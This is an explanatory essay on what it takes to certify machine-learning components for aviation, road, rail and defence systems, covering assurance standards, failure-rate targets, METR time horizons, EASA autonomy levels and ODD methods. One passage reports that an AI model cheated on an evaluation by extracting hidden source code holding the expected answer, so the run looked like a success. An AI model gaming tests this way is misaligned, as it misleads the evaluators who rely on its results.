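# Conditions for Using Machine Learning Where Errors Can Kill: Aviation, Transport and Defence

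## What a safety-critical system is and what changes when part of it is learned

A safety-critical system is an engineered system whose failure can injure or kill people. Examples include an airliner's flight controls, a car's stability control and the equipment that brakes a train when its driver misses a signal. For decades, the software in such systems has consisted of rules that some people wrote and others checked. In machine learning, a training procedure instead adjusts the numbers inside a model, often millions of them, until the model's outputs fit a large collection of examples. These models can pick out a pedestrian in a camera image, a task on which hand-written rules never did well, so manufacturers and armed forces want to use them in vehicles, aircraft, trains and weapons. The methods that made the older software trustworthy cannot be applied to these models in any simple way.

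### Basic terms

A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm. A failure is an event in which the system or part of it does not do what it should. A learned component is a part of the system whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than written rules.

| | Aircraft | Road | Rail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-critical system | Flight control system | Collision avoidance system | Automatic train protection |
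| Hazard | The aircraft is too low on approach and the crew does not know it | A pedestrian is ahead and the car has not detected her | The train is approaching an obstacle that nothing has detected |
| Failure | The system computes a wrong height | The car does not brake when it should | The brake command never reaches the brakes |
| Learned component | A neural network that finds the runway in camera images | A neural network that finds pedestrians | A neural network that looks for obstacles on the track |

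Of the learned components in the bottom row, only the one for road vehicles was in wide use by the end of 2024. *ML meets aerospace* (Luettig, Akhiat and Daw, 2024) reported that commercial aircraft carried no AI components, not even in their entertainment systems. The main source for this subject is the US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a consensus study by an expert committee. For rail, it lists only conventional equipment such as train control and automatic train protection.

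No system is free of risk, which the committee defines as a combination of how often harm occurs and how severe it is. A system counts as safe when its risk is below the tolerable level, meaning the level that society accepts in a given setting. People may accept risks in a military aircraft that they would not accept if the same aircraft carried paying passengers, and the Wright brothers accepted far more risk than either. Under conventional safety methods, commercial jets had a fatality risk of 0.11 per million flights in 2022, according to the National Academies. At that rate, someone who flew every day would on average go about 25,000 years before a fatal accident.

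### How conventional software earns trust

Aviation has the most explicit procedure. Its standard for airborne software, DO-178C, sets objectives that a developer must meet but mostly leaves out the reasons for them. The worse the possible effect of a software fault, the more objectives apply. In *Explicate '78*, a NASA report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, Holloway and Graydon (2018) reconstructed the argument that the standard implies. At its simplest, it has two premises. The software's requirements must correctly refine what the aircraft system needs from the software, and the finished program must satisfy those requirements. Both are necessary, since a program can meet all its requirements and still fail at its job if they are badly written.

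Standards for cars and railways follow a similar pattern. Suppose a train must never run much faster than the permitted speed. Engineers turn this into a software requirement: if the measured speed exceeds the permitted speed by more than 5 km/h, command the emergency brake within half a second. A programmer writes a few lines of code that compare the two speeds and records which requirement they implement. Testers then try the program at 4, 5 and 6 km/h over the limit.

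After that, the testers give the program faulty inputs, such as a speed sensor that sends nothing or a negative number, or two sensors that disagree. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* lists equipment failures, invalid inputs and degraded sensor data among the abnormal conditions that certification covers. Finally, the testers measure which parts of the program their tests have run. If no test reached a line, then a test or a requirement is missing, or the line should not be there.

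Engineers can follow the recorded links between requirements, code and tests in both directions. They can start from a requirement and check that code and a test exist for it, or they can trace a failed test back to its requirement. NASA notes in its software handbook that the failure may stem from a requirement that was unclear or incomplete.

All this establishes that the program is correct, but, as Holloway and Graydon stress, a correct program is safe only if its requirements already contain everything needed for safety. DO-178C leaves that question to a separate safety assessment of the whole system. If the assessment misses a hazard, a developer can follow the standard and still build a program that meets its requirements but is unsafe. The arrangement has worked because requirements are written in sentences that people can read and dispute.

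### Which steps a trained model breaks

Suppose the train has a camera and a neural network that must detect any person on the track within 300 metres. No engineer can define what a person looks like in terms of pixels, so the training images have to serve as the definition. According to the National Academies, the specification of a learned component is a set of training examples. Such a specification is always incomplete, because nobody can collect every combination of figure, clothing, light and weather. Safety therefore depends on the assumption that the model behaves sensibly in cases that fall between the examples.

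A machine-learning system can learn a rule that no one asked for. The National Academies describe a system for telling bears from dogs that treated snow in the background as critical evidence for a bear. A reviewer would have found nothing wrong with the system's requirements. Engineers also cannot easily measure how well a set of images covers the conditions that matter, because every image is far from every other when compared pixel by pixel, and because many projects train on data gathered for another purpose.

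Tracing requirements to code is the next practice to fail. In the braking program, a reviewer can point to the lines that implement the speed requirement. The network's behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers, none of which belongs to any particular requirement. Luettig and colleagues went through DO-178C to see how much tracing is still possible. Developers can derive requirements for the data from the requirements for the system (so many images at night, so many at long range) and check the data against them, but a gap remains between the data and what the model does. Measuring which code the tests have run does not close this gap, because the program that runs a typical network performs much the same multiplications for every image, and a single photograph can exercise nearly all of it. Researchers have tried counting neurons instead of lines of code, but that count does not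 show how much of the model's behaviour the tests have covered either.

Our knowledge of a learned model's errors is statistical, even though most image classifiers give the same answer when shown the same picture twice. Training reduces the average error on the examples, seldom to zero, and even zero error on them would guarantee nothing about new images. Reducing the average also favours common cases at the expense of rare ones, such as a person lying on a railway track.

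Luettig and colleagues consider a requirement that a model recognise an object with 98 percent probability. Tests can show that the model meets it, but the safety engineer must still show that the other 2 percent do no harm, including on untested images. The model may also stop meeting the requirement, because its surroundings change while it stays the same. Aviation standards use the word "error" only for human mistakes, such as those in a requirement or a design, which can later cause failures. A learned component can fail in service even if its developers made no such mistake, and a procedure for finding mistakes does little to prevent that kind of failure.

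Aviation already accepts statistical performance in some systems. The same paper gives the example of satellite navigation, where one rule requires a position accurate to 0.124 nautical miles with 95 percent probability. But engineers know the main sources of error and can model some of them, and the equipment must promptly warn its user when the position is unusable, though pilots have complained that the warning does not always come. A learned component would need something comparable before this precedent did much to justify its use.

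The last difference is in how the system responds to small changes of input. The braking program changes its answer only at 5 km/h over the limit, so a few well-chosen tests are enough to check it. Nobody knows which changes to an image will change a classifier's answer. The National Academies reproduce a photograph of a school bus that the network AlexNet classified correctly. After someone altered many pixels by tiny amounts, the network classified it as an ostrich, though the two pictures look identical to a human. Stickers on real objects have also fooled vision systems. On RobustBench, a benchmark that measures how often models still answer correctly under such attacks, researchers had not got much above 70 percent. The obvious remedy would be a mathematical proof that no small change can alter the answer, and this works for small networks on small images. The National Academies judged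 such methods to be orders of magnitude short of handling the perception models then in use. They add that the effects of fog or snow often can't be reduced to the simple pixel changes that such proofs cover.

Much of the old procedure still applies. Hazard analysis covers the whole system, regardless of how each part was made, and the ordinary code around the model can go through DO-178C as before. But developers can no longer trace a particular behaviour of the model to a written requirement, since they added the model because they could not write its requirements in full.

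### Reading 97.0 percent against 10⁻⁹

According to the National Academies, the best computer vision algorithm correctly classified 97.0 percent of images on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs that are each labelled with an object they contain. A common baseline for a safety-critical system is an error rate of 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion. The National Academies committee concluded that existing machine-learning methods alone cannot close this gap. The New Lines Institute (2026), a think tank, repeated that conclusion in March and wrote that benchmark scores keep rising without a matching gain in real-world reliability. This is a policy opinion that relies on the committee's study and adds no new measurements.

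The conclusion holds, but the two numbers measure different things. The first comes from *EfficientNet* (Tan and Le, 2019), which reported 97.0 percent top-5 accuracy. This measure counts an answer as right if the correct label is among the model's five best guesses. A vehicle has to act on one answer, so the more relevant figure is 84.3 percent, which is how often the model's first guess was right. However, the 97.0 percent figure was six years old when the study came out, and *EfficientNet* had excluded models pretrained on 3.5 billion Instagram photographs from its comparison, so the figure was never an upper limit on accuracy.

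The larger difficulty is the unit. ImageNet accuracy is a rate per image. The committee gives no unit for 10⁻⁹, but such a requirement is normally a rate per hour, and in aviation engineers set it per flight hour. Converting one rate to the other requires facts that the benchmark does not contain. Suppose a car's camera takes ten images a second, and the car meets ten pedestrians an hour, each in view for three seconds, or 30 images. Suppose also that the model misses the pedestrian in 3 percent of images, and that the hazard arises only if it misses the same pedestrian in all 30.

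If the misses were independent, the chance of 30 in a row would be 0.03³⁰, or about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁶, and the car would beat any target yet set. But if whatever hides a pedestrian in the first image, such as a dark coat at night, also hides her in the other 29, the model misses 3 percent of pedestrians entirely, or 0.3 an hour. The same accuracy per image is compatible with both results and everything in between. Consecutive images look much alike, so real misses tend to come in runs, whose length depends on the particular camera and roads. An ImageNet score also counts confusing two breeds of dog as an error equal to missing a person.

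So the two numbers can't be used to measure the gap, though its existence is hard to dispute. Luettig and colleagues call the calculation of a failure rate per flight hour for a learned component an open research question, so a developer who claimed a rate of 10⁻⁹ for a model on its own would have no accepted way to support the claim. The committee would apply the low failure rate to the whole system rather than to the model. The system could meet it by, for example, adding radar and lidar (ranging by laser) that still work when the camera fails.

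### Four properties that learned components lack

The National Academies name four properties other than accuracy that a component needs before engineers can build it into a safety-critical system, though higher accuracy would also help. Their study describes what was known at the end of 2024, and they expected the field to move on quickly, so the list is a baseline for judging newer methods.

Uncertainty quantification is the ability to state, for each input, how far the output can be trusted. If the uncertainty is low, high accuracy must be guaranteed, and if it is high, the rest of the system must take precautions, such as slowing the car. The uncertainty estimates have to be calibrated, so that outputs given 99 percent confidence should be right 99 percent of the time. Workable methods exist for simple labels. One, conformal prediction, returns a set of possible labels with a stated probability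 that the set contains the true one. The National Academies found no general method for more complex outputs, such as the future paths of every car and cyclist in view.

Traceability, which the committee pairs with explanation, means that engineers can follow a wrong output back to its cause. The cause may be particular training data, or the system may have left its operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions of place, weather, speed and traffic in which it should work. Some tools mark the parts of an image on which an answer depended. They might well have shown that the system was relying on the snow behind the bears, but using them takes a lot of labour.

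Competence modelling is the ability to detect that an input lies outside what the model has learned to handle. The committee's example is an X-ray that shows a disease absent from the training data. This may be the hardest of the four. A network learns only the features that its training task required, so it can fail to distinguish an unfamiliar object from familiar ones if they differ only in other features. Developers can test a novelty detector only on novelties they have thought of, and the National Academies concede that no one can check before deployment whether these represent the novelties the system will encounter.

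Finally, robustness means that the component stays accurate under a known range of disturbances to its input. Somebody has to state that range before anyone can test the component against it.

### The order of the steps

People who build, buy or approve a safety-critical system with a learned part usually start with a working demonstration, and they first need to establish how little it proves. They then need to decide what the model may do and how often it may fail, because every later test depends on that failure rate. The next steps, which depend on these decisions, are to build and verify the model, design the system around it so that a wrong output does no harm, and give the people involved a role they can perform. The developer then has to show that the whole system meets its reliability target, put the evidence into a safety case (a structured argument that the system is safe enough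 for a stated use) and win approval. Release follows in stages, with a way to find and correct faults in service. Military users face the same questions, but the tolerable risk and the people who decide on it are different.

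## Why a working demonstration says little about readiness

A working demonstration shows that a system can do its job at least once, under the conditions of that day. Getting that far with a learned component takes very little work. A developer can download a trained pedestrian detector, connect it to a camera and have it drawing boxes around people in the street the same afternoon. With a general-purpose model, describing the task in a prompt can be enough.

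A demonstration includes only the situations that come up while it runs, and most of those are common. Deaths mostly come from rare situations, because a system that failed dangerously in common ones would never reach the road. Suppose a self-driving car mishandles a kind of event that it meets on average once in 100,000 miles, such as a mattress falling off a lorry. On a 2,850-mile drive across the United States, the car has a 97 percent chance of never meeting such an event. A fleet that covers a million miles a month will meet about ten in that time.

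### What removing bugs does to the failure rate

Software engineers measured rare failures in ordinary programs long ago. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* reproduces data from an experiment by Nagel and Skrivan, who recorded how often six programs failed as testers removed one bug after another. The first two columns below give their figures for one program, A1. The other two are calculated from these, assuming that each input has the same independent chance of causing a failure.

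| Bugs removed | Failure probability per input | Average number of inputs until a failure | Chance that a demonstration of 50 inputs goes perfectly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9803 | 1 | 0% |
| 2 | 0.1068 | 9 | 0.4% |
| 3 | 0.002602 | 384 | 88% |
| 4 | 0.002104 | 475 | 90% |
| 5 | 0.001176 | 850 | 94% |
| 6 | 0.0007659 | 1,306 | 96% |

Removing the second and third bugs cut the failure probability about 377-fold, while removing three more cut it only 3.4-fold. An audience that watched 50 inputs would probably have seen no failures with either three or six bugs removed. Yet even the last version is useless for anything safety-critical, because flight control software handles ten or more inputs a second, and at that rate A1 would fail about every two minutes.

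A1 is one of six programs, and the sharp bend in its figures may be partly chance. Butler and Finelli describe all six with a simpler model, in which each bug removed divides the failure probability by a constant factor. The factor is about 4 for A1 and ranges from 1.7 to 37 across the six programs. In this model, each repair still cuts the failure probability by the same factor, but the next bug takes longer to find. Testers need about 1,000 inputs to see a failure in a program that fails once in 1,000 inputs, and about 10,000 in one that fails once in 10,000. Each tenfold cut therefore takes about ten times as much testing as the one before, which is why Butler and Finelli concluded that no practical amount of testing could establish the failure rates that aircraft need.

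All six were conventional programs, with no learned parts. A learned component doesn't have bugs in quite the same sense, but it gets some kinds of input wrong, and its developers find the common kinds first. A programmer can often fix a bug by changing a few lines, but the developer of a learned model has to collect more examples of the situation, label them and train the model again. If the situation comes up once in 100,000 miles, collecting 1,000 examples from ordinary driving takes about 100 million miles. Developers can simulate it instead, but, as the National Academies point out, the simulated scenes may differ from the real ones in ways that matter. Retraining also changes the numbers that all the model's other answers depend on, so the developer has to check the old cases again.

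Cases that were rare in training can also become common in use, and because training favours common cases, error rates then rise. The National Academies give the example of a medical imaging system trained at a university hospital and then installed in a hospital with very different patients. They also describe many of the proposed settings as open worlds, where new kinds of object and vehicle keep appearing even inside the operational design domain. Testers therefore can't hope to find every failure eventually, as they might with a conventional program.

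### Thirty years from 98 percent

On 23 July 1995, Dean Pomerleau and Todd Jochem of Carnegie Mellon University set out across the United States in a minivan that steered itself. The computer steered for 2,797 of 2,849 miles (98.2 percent), according to an article by Jochem that Crowe (2015) introduces in *Back to the Future*. The team had built the vehicle and its software in about four months for under $20,000, using one camera and one computer that was modest even then. Their program, RALPH, replaced a neural network that Pomerleau had improved about as much as he could, so this history covers automated driving in general, not only its learned components.

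RALPH steered for 98.2 percent of the miles, but that was only part of the driving. According to *No Hands Across America!* from Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute, the researchers worked the throttle and brake themselves. The percentage also doesn't measure how often the system failed. The other 52 miles could have been five stretches of about ten miles each or 500 stretches of a tenth of a mile, and in the second case a person would have had to take over about every six miles. The causes of failure listed in Carnegie Mellon University's *Look, Ma, No Hands* (2015) were ordinary: new asphalt without lane markings, low sun and shadows.

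Twenty years later the car-parts supplier Delphi sent an Audi 3,400 miles across the country. Durbin (2015) reported in *Autonomous car completes 3,400-mile US road trip* that the car steered itself 99 percent of the time and that its drivers took over only in very tricky situations, such as a construction zone. In two decades, the share left to humans had fallen from 1.8 percent to 1 percent. Those figures understate Delphi's progress, because its car did the driving and not only the steering, but neither car could have made the trip with nobody in the driver's seat.

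The forecasts were more optimistic. In 1991 the US Congress approved $650 million to develop the technology for fully autonomous cars, according to InsideEVs. Six years later a group of companies and universities demonstrated an automated highway system, and the Federal Highway Administration imagined drivers sending faxes or reading a novel on the way, in a passage LAist quotes. Pomerleau recalled in 2015 that, at the time of his own drive, he and his colleagues had thought fully autonomous driving was 10 to 20 years away. Twenty years had passed, and Delphi's drivers were still taking the wheel at roadworks. He now expected autonomous vehicles to be commercially available in probably another five or ten years. Carnegie Mellon University noted that virtually every carmaker was already working on them, along with Google and Uber.

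How far that second forecast missed depends on what counts as available. Jochem told Lindahl (2026) in March 2026 that five years earlier he would never have trusted a self-driving car in a city. He now rated robotaxis as on a par with human drivers, but only in cities that the systems know and where they have been extensively tested. So Pomerleau's 2015 forecast came roughly true for taxi rides in certain places. The driving he had forecast in 1995, which was not limited to particular cities, was by then more than ten years overdue.

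Engineers count reliability in nines. A reliability of 99 percent is two nines, 99.9 percent is three, and each further nine means a tenth as many failures. Jochem told Lindahl that the last 0.00001 percent of cases are often the hardest to learn. For example, he said, some people in Pittsburgh reserve a parking space in winter by putting a chair in it. A car has to learn what the chair means, which a person understands at once.

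Tesla's driver-assistance system provides a rough measure of how long each added nine of reliability takes. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) that the distance the system travels before the driver takes over doubled about every 20 months. A tenfold improvement, which adds one nine, takes 3.3 doublings, or about five and a half years at that pace. The data are weak because they come from surveys and tracking apps, drivers may switch the system on only where they expect it to work well, and most takeovers would not have ended in a crash. METR thinks Waymo, which runs robotaxis, is probably far ahead of Tesla, but it lacked the data to measure this.

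### Models that need only a prompt

A general-purpose model removes even the four months of building. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon, a measure METR publishes for these models. It shows how much the length of task a model can complete depends on the success rate required. METR times human experts on a set of tasks, has the model try the same tasks, and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the time the humans needed. The 50 percent horizon is the task length, in human time, at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. It is not the length of time a model can work unattended.

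METR put the 50 percent horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the length of task it completes half the time, at 16 hours or more. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. At 80 percent success, the horizon was only just over 3 hours according to Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon*, though the technology writer Ramez Naam reads 4 hours off METR's chart in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. On either figure, users who want the model to fail one time in five rather than half the time have to give it tasks at most a quarter as long.

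These are self-contained software tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with results that a program can check, and driving a train is not that kind of task. An 80 percent success rate is also far below any safety target, and no railway would accept it in an emergency brake.

METR doesn't publish a 99 percent horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds 99 percent of the time. METR (2026) estimated that measuring one would take about 300 highly varied tasks in every band of task length, almost none of them faulty. If 2 percent of the tasks were broken, even a perfect model would score 98 percent, and its 99 percent horizon would come out as zero.

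One can guess the task length at which the model would succeed 99 percent of the time from the two figures that exist, 16 hours at 50 percent and 3 hours at 80 percent. A curve of the kind METR fits, drawn through both points, gives just under 4 minutes. If the model instead had a constant chance of failing in each hour of a task, the 50 percent figure alone would imply 14 minutes. The guess depends heavily on the assumed curve, and even a 99 percent success rate means failing one task in 100.

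Repeating a demonstration provides less evidence of readiness than one might expect. METR found that on tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A presenter who picks a task from the first group can repeat it many times without revealing the model's failures on the others.

The test set-up matters too. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI launched in September 2026, scored 99.9 percent on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3 with one set of supporting software and 62.7 percent with the benchmark's neutral set, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, in June, the result depended heavily on how METR treated runs in which the model had cheated. In one task, the model had extracted hidden source code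 that detailed the expected answer, which would have looked like a success to anyone who saw only the output.

In November 2026, METR extended its measurements to models' ability to do AI research (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes the new tasks as much longer and more open-ended than the old ones. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but the models were weaker where the work called for judgement. The models also designed evaluations, but METR's staff found none of them useful. This weakness is a concern for safety engineers because deciding what to do in a situation that nobody foresaw takes judgement.

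### Average capability and rare failures

The models' average capability is improving fast, which gives some support to the argument that the gap will soon close. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* found that the 50 percent horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and METR thought the doubling time might have fallen to four months in 2024. The trend held up well when ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data with the uncertainty in the human times included. The doubling time always changed by less than 10 percent, although a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 either way.

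A system's average success rate can double while its failure rate falls by less than a third. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often the company's agents complete real research tasks on their own. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23 percent in March 2026 to 46 percent in October, so the failure rate fell from 77 to 54 percent. The average also combines very different success rates, from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing code for the systems that run finished models.

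Naam used such company data to calculate an 80 percent horizon for real work, meaning the length of task that AI completes successfully 80 percent of the time. The result was about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google, compared with several hours on the benchmark scale. Some of the difference arises because METR times people who are new to a project and therefore slow, which raises the benchmark figure. The OpenAI figure also includes Naam's own upward adjustment for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools.

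METR offers a better argument for optimism. The 50 and 80 percent horizons have risen along very similar trends, so it expects horizons at higher reliability to do the same. In METR's typical curve, each doubling of the horizon divides the odds of failure on a task of fixed length by about 1.8. If METR is right about the trend, getting from one failure in five to one in a million would take about 21 doublings, or seven years at four months each and twelve years at seven months each. That would be quick enough that a buyer who believed it might simply wait.

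The evidence for the premise is weak. METR concedes in its January note that the 80 percent figure isn't fully independent of the 50 percent one, since both come from a single curve with two adjustable numbers. Some of the similarity between the trends therefore results from the shared curve, and METR has no measurements near one failure in a million. When it compared different fields, driving was the only one for which it used records from real operation instead of a benchmark. Driving had a doubling time of 20 months, compared with two to six months for the software and reasoning benchmarks. One case with poor data can't settle the matter, but driving is the closest of these cases to a safety-critical system.

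Fewer failures don't necessarily mean proportionally less work. METR expects that a model that needs half as many human interventions will probably fail in more complex ways, so each intervention will take more labour. A lower average failure rate still helps, because it leaves the rest of the system with fewer errors to catch, but it can't replace a count of the dangerous failures that remain.

### Signs that a project has mistaken a demonstration for readiness

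- The team reports the share of miles, images or tasks that went well, and nobody can turn it into dangerous failures per hour or per demand.
- The people who built the model chose the test cases after seeing what it could do.
- A person supervised every run, and nobody has gone through the takeovers to work out what would have happened without one.
- The team explains each failure as a special case, such as low sun or fresh asphalt, but doesn't count how often special cases come up.
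- The schedule assumes that the last steps will go as fast as the first. A team that reached 98 percent in four months still doesn't know how long 99.99 percent will take.
- Results drop sharply when outsiders run the test with their own equipment or on their own roads.
- After retraining, the team repeats only the tests that the model failed last time.
- The plan for the remaining failures is to wait for the next model, and nobody has written down the failure rate that it would have to reach.

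## Deciding what the model may do and how rarely it may fail

A team can't set a failure rate for a model until it has decided what counts as a failure, which depends on the model's job. It therefore has to define the job first, then identify the hazards, assess their severity, decide the model's authority and its conditions of use, and set the failure rate last. Teams often start instead from the accuracy their model already has and look for a target that it meets.

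In a hypothetical example, a town wants a driverless shuttle to carry passengers between its railway station and its hospital at no more than 25 km/h. The builder proposes using a neural network to find pedestrians in camera images.

### The job, and whether it needs a learned model

Under the 2024 guidance on machine learning from EASA, the European Union's aviation safety regulator, the applicant starts by listing everyone who will use the system, their training and the tasks they will do with it. A concept of operations then describes the use in scenarios, including some in which the system performs badly. In a later paper for regulators in Asia and the Pacific, EASA (2026) suggested also asking what the system should not be used for. On the shuttle, for example, someone will eventually propose using the pedestrian detector to check that the doorway is clear before the doors close, but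 the training images may not include any hands at that distance.

"Improve pedestrian safety" states a purpose, and no test could show that a shuttle had failed at it. A testable function would be "command the brakes whenever a person is in the shuttle's path or about to step into it, early enough to stop", although "about to" still needs a definition.

The builder should then ask whether a method without machine learning would be good enough. A laser scanner and a short program can stop the shuttle for anything in its path. Engineers can verify this program in the conventional way, but the shuttle will also stop for plastic bags and low branches. The town could also fence the route or cut the speed to walking pace. If passengers accept the result, the shuttle doesn't need a learned model, or needs one only to make the ride smoother, where its errors would cause delays but not kill anyone.

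Sometimes a neural network is used to save memory rather than for perception. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2025) describes ACAS X, which advises pilots how to avoid a mid-air collision. It looks up its advice in precalculated tables that are so large they are hard to store on certified aircraft computers. Neural networks can compress the tables but lose some of the content, so engineers have proposed a hybrid called Safety Net that saves memory and still guarantees the right values. A buyer could reasonably ask what it would cost to add memory instead.

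According to EASA, some applicants are moving back towards knowledge-based AI, which works from explicit rules and logic, because of aviation's safety standards. If nobody can show how the simple alternative did on the same tests as the machine-learning model, the project team probably didn't consider using it.

### Hazards and their severity

In a hazard analysis, analysts go through each function and work out what follows if the system fails to perform it, performs it late or performs it when it shouldn't. For the shuttle's detector, a first list might look like this.

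| What the detector does | What follows | Worst credible outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Misses a pedestrian | The shuttle does not brake | The pedestrian dies |
| Detects her too late | The shuttle brakes but cannot stop in time | The pedestrian dies |
| Detects someone who is not there | The shuttle brakes hard for nothing | A frail passenger falls and breaks a hip |
| Stops working | The shuttle notices and halts | Passengers are stranded in the road |

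The first three can happen when every part is working, so an analyst used to looking for broken equipment can overlook them. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, found such an oversight in a published analysis of an aircraft emergency braking system. While the aircraft taxis, a neural network looks for no-entry signs in camera images, and the system alerts the crew if they are heading for a prohibited area. The earlier analysis listed false alerts as a hazard but treated a missing alert as a loss of the alerting function. Pai points out that an alert can also be missing while the whole system is running normally, which is the failure to expect from a learned component.

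Severity depends on the setting as much as on the failure. The analysts rated a missing alert as minor because pilots watch for the signs themselves and the alert is an extra layer of protection. If the aircraft had no pilot, the same missed sign could put it on a road full of vehicles. The rating also assumes that pilots will look as carefully with the alert as they did without it. Anyone who approves such a system should ask what supports that assumption, since the alert is meant for distracted crews.

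### How much authority the model gets

EASA sorts AI systems by how decisions pass between the system and the person using it. The 2024 guidance defined Levels 1A to 3B, and EASA's 2026 paper also lists a Level 0 for systems with no link to decisions.

| Level | What the system does | Authority of the person |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no direct user and no link to decisions | Not applicable |
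| 1A | Helps a person gather or analyse information | Full |
| 1B | Helps a person choose between options | Full |
| 2A | Carries out decisions and actions that the person can check and override one by one | Full |
| 2B | Takes some decisions itself while the person supervises and can step in | Partial |
| 3A | Decides and acts, while the person can override it after an alert | Limited |
| 3B | Decides and acts with nobody involved | None |

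Software that suggests a radio frequency, which the pilot accepts or changes, is at Level 1B. An automatic landing that the pilot can break off is at 2A. A virtual co-pilot that shares tasks with the human pilot and discusses them with her would be at 2B, and a fleet of drones whose supervisor steps in only when alerted would be at 3A. EASA tells applicants to classify the system by the highest level it can reach, to consider the whole task rather than small pieces of it, and to assume the higher level when in doubt.

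A Level 1A display that wrongly shows a clear runway can kill as many people as a Level 3 autopilot, so EASA combines these levels with aviation's development assurance levels. Those run from A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, through B, for hazardous failures, down to E, for software with no effect on safety. In its 2024 guidance, EASA said it would at first accept no learned component that contained items at level A or B. For models that learn from unlabelled data, it would accept only level D. EASA (2026) released a third issue of the guidance for comment in June, extending it to Level 3, where the person may be far away or absent.

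The scheme covers aviation, but it is useful for the shuttle too. The machine has authority over emergency braking, because at 25 km/h the shuttle covers about 21 metres in the three seconds that a person might need to notice a problem and react. Having an operator watch the shuttle's cameras from a control room therefore does not make emergency braking Level 2. The builder can keep the decision to set off again after a stop at a lower level by requiring the operator's consent.

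Giving the model less authority usually makes approval easier, but it also gives a person more work, which they may not be able to do. EASA warns that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough by itself.

### Writing down the conditions of use

The term "operational design domain" (ODD) has two meanings. In the car industry, it describes the conditions in which the whole vehicle is designed to operate. EASA calls that the operational domain and uses "ODD" for a more detailed description of the conditions that the learned component has to handle. For the shuttle, "rain up to 10 mm an hour" belongs to the operational domain. The detector's ODD would add the number of water drops on the lens, the brightness of the image and the smallest size in pixels at which a pedestrian appears. Developers need this detail to decide which images to collect.

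A vague ODD might read "urban streets in normal weather". Nobody can check whether a set of images covers normal weather, and no monitor can detect when the shuttle has left the ODD. After a crash, the builder can argue that the weather was not normal.

*Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework* proposes a more disciplined method. Developers first draw up a hierarchy of attributes, grouped into scenery, environment and things that move. They then write statements that include or exclude a range of each attribute. An operational domain is complete only if it covers every attribute that matters for safety, and a safety argument based on an incomplete domain has a gap. Suppose the shuttle's list covers rain, fog and darkness but not the angle of the sun. For a few weeks each spring and autumn, the sun rises directly in line with Station Road, and the camera sees almost nothing even though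 every attribute on the list is within its range.

Even a complete list of ranges can mislead, because the attributes depend on one another. If the ODD allows speeds up to 25 km/h and rain up to 10 mm an hour, it also allows both at once, even if the builder tested heavy rain only at 10 km/h. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) argues that experts can hardly foresee some of these dependencies, especially those involving weather. The team, at the German Aerospace Center, derives the ODD from recorded conditions.

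A simple way to do that is to plot the recordings as points and stretch a convex hull around them, like a rubber band. For the shuttle, one straight edge would run from 25 km/h in dry weather to 10 km/h in rain of 10 mm an hour, so the hull would allow 17 km/h in rain of 5 mm an hour. But if the first drops on the lens degrade the image most, the safe speed in that rain may be only 12 km/h. Christensen and colleagues reject convex hulls for this reason.

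They place a bell-shaped bump on every recorded condition instead. The bump has height 1 at the recording and falls off as exp(−d²/2), where d is the distance measured in widths of the bump. The method combines the heights α₁, α₂ and so on at a point x into a single score:

α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁)(1 − α₂)…(1 − αₙ)

A condition one width away from a single recording scores 0.61, and one that is one width away from each of two recordings scores 0.85. A condition is inside the ODD if its score reaches a threshold. To choose the threshold, the developers hold back some valid recordings and decide what share of valid conditions they will accept excluding by mistake. If they also have recordings from outside the ODD, the method shrinks the bumps nearest to those recordings until they all score below the threshold.

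The same data always produce the same ODD, regardless of their order, so an approver can repeat the calculation. The method can also represent curved boundaries. But someone still has to decide which recordings count as valid, and the method can't recover an attribute that nobody recorded, such as the angle of the sun. Nor does having many recordings in some condition show that the model works there. Experts should choose the attributes and the hard limits, and data should be used to find how the attributes depend on one another.

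### The target tables

Aviation ties the permitted failure rate to severity. The limits below apply to large aeroplanes and are averages per flight hour.

| Severity | Typical effect | Highest probability per flight hour | One failure in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ | 1 billion hours |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few occupants | 10⁻⁷ | 10 million hours |
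| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | 10⁻⁵ | 100,000 hours |
| Minor | Slightly smaller margins or more work for the crew | 10⁻³ | 1,000 hours |

The limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour came from accident records and a rough count of possible catastrophic failures. Large aeroplanes once had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and system failures caused about a tenth of these, or 10⁻⁷ per hour. Regulators assumed that an aeroplane had about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided this rate equally among them, which gave 10⁻⁹ for each. The limit therefore applies to each kind of failure separately, and a builder who allots all of it to one component leaves nothing for the others that can cause the same failure.

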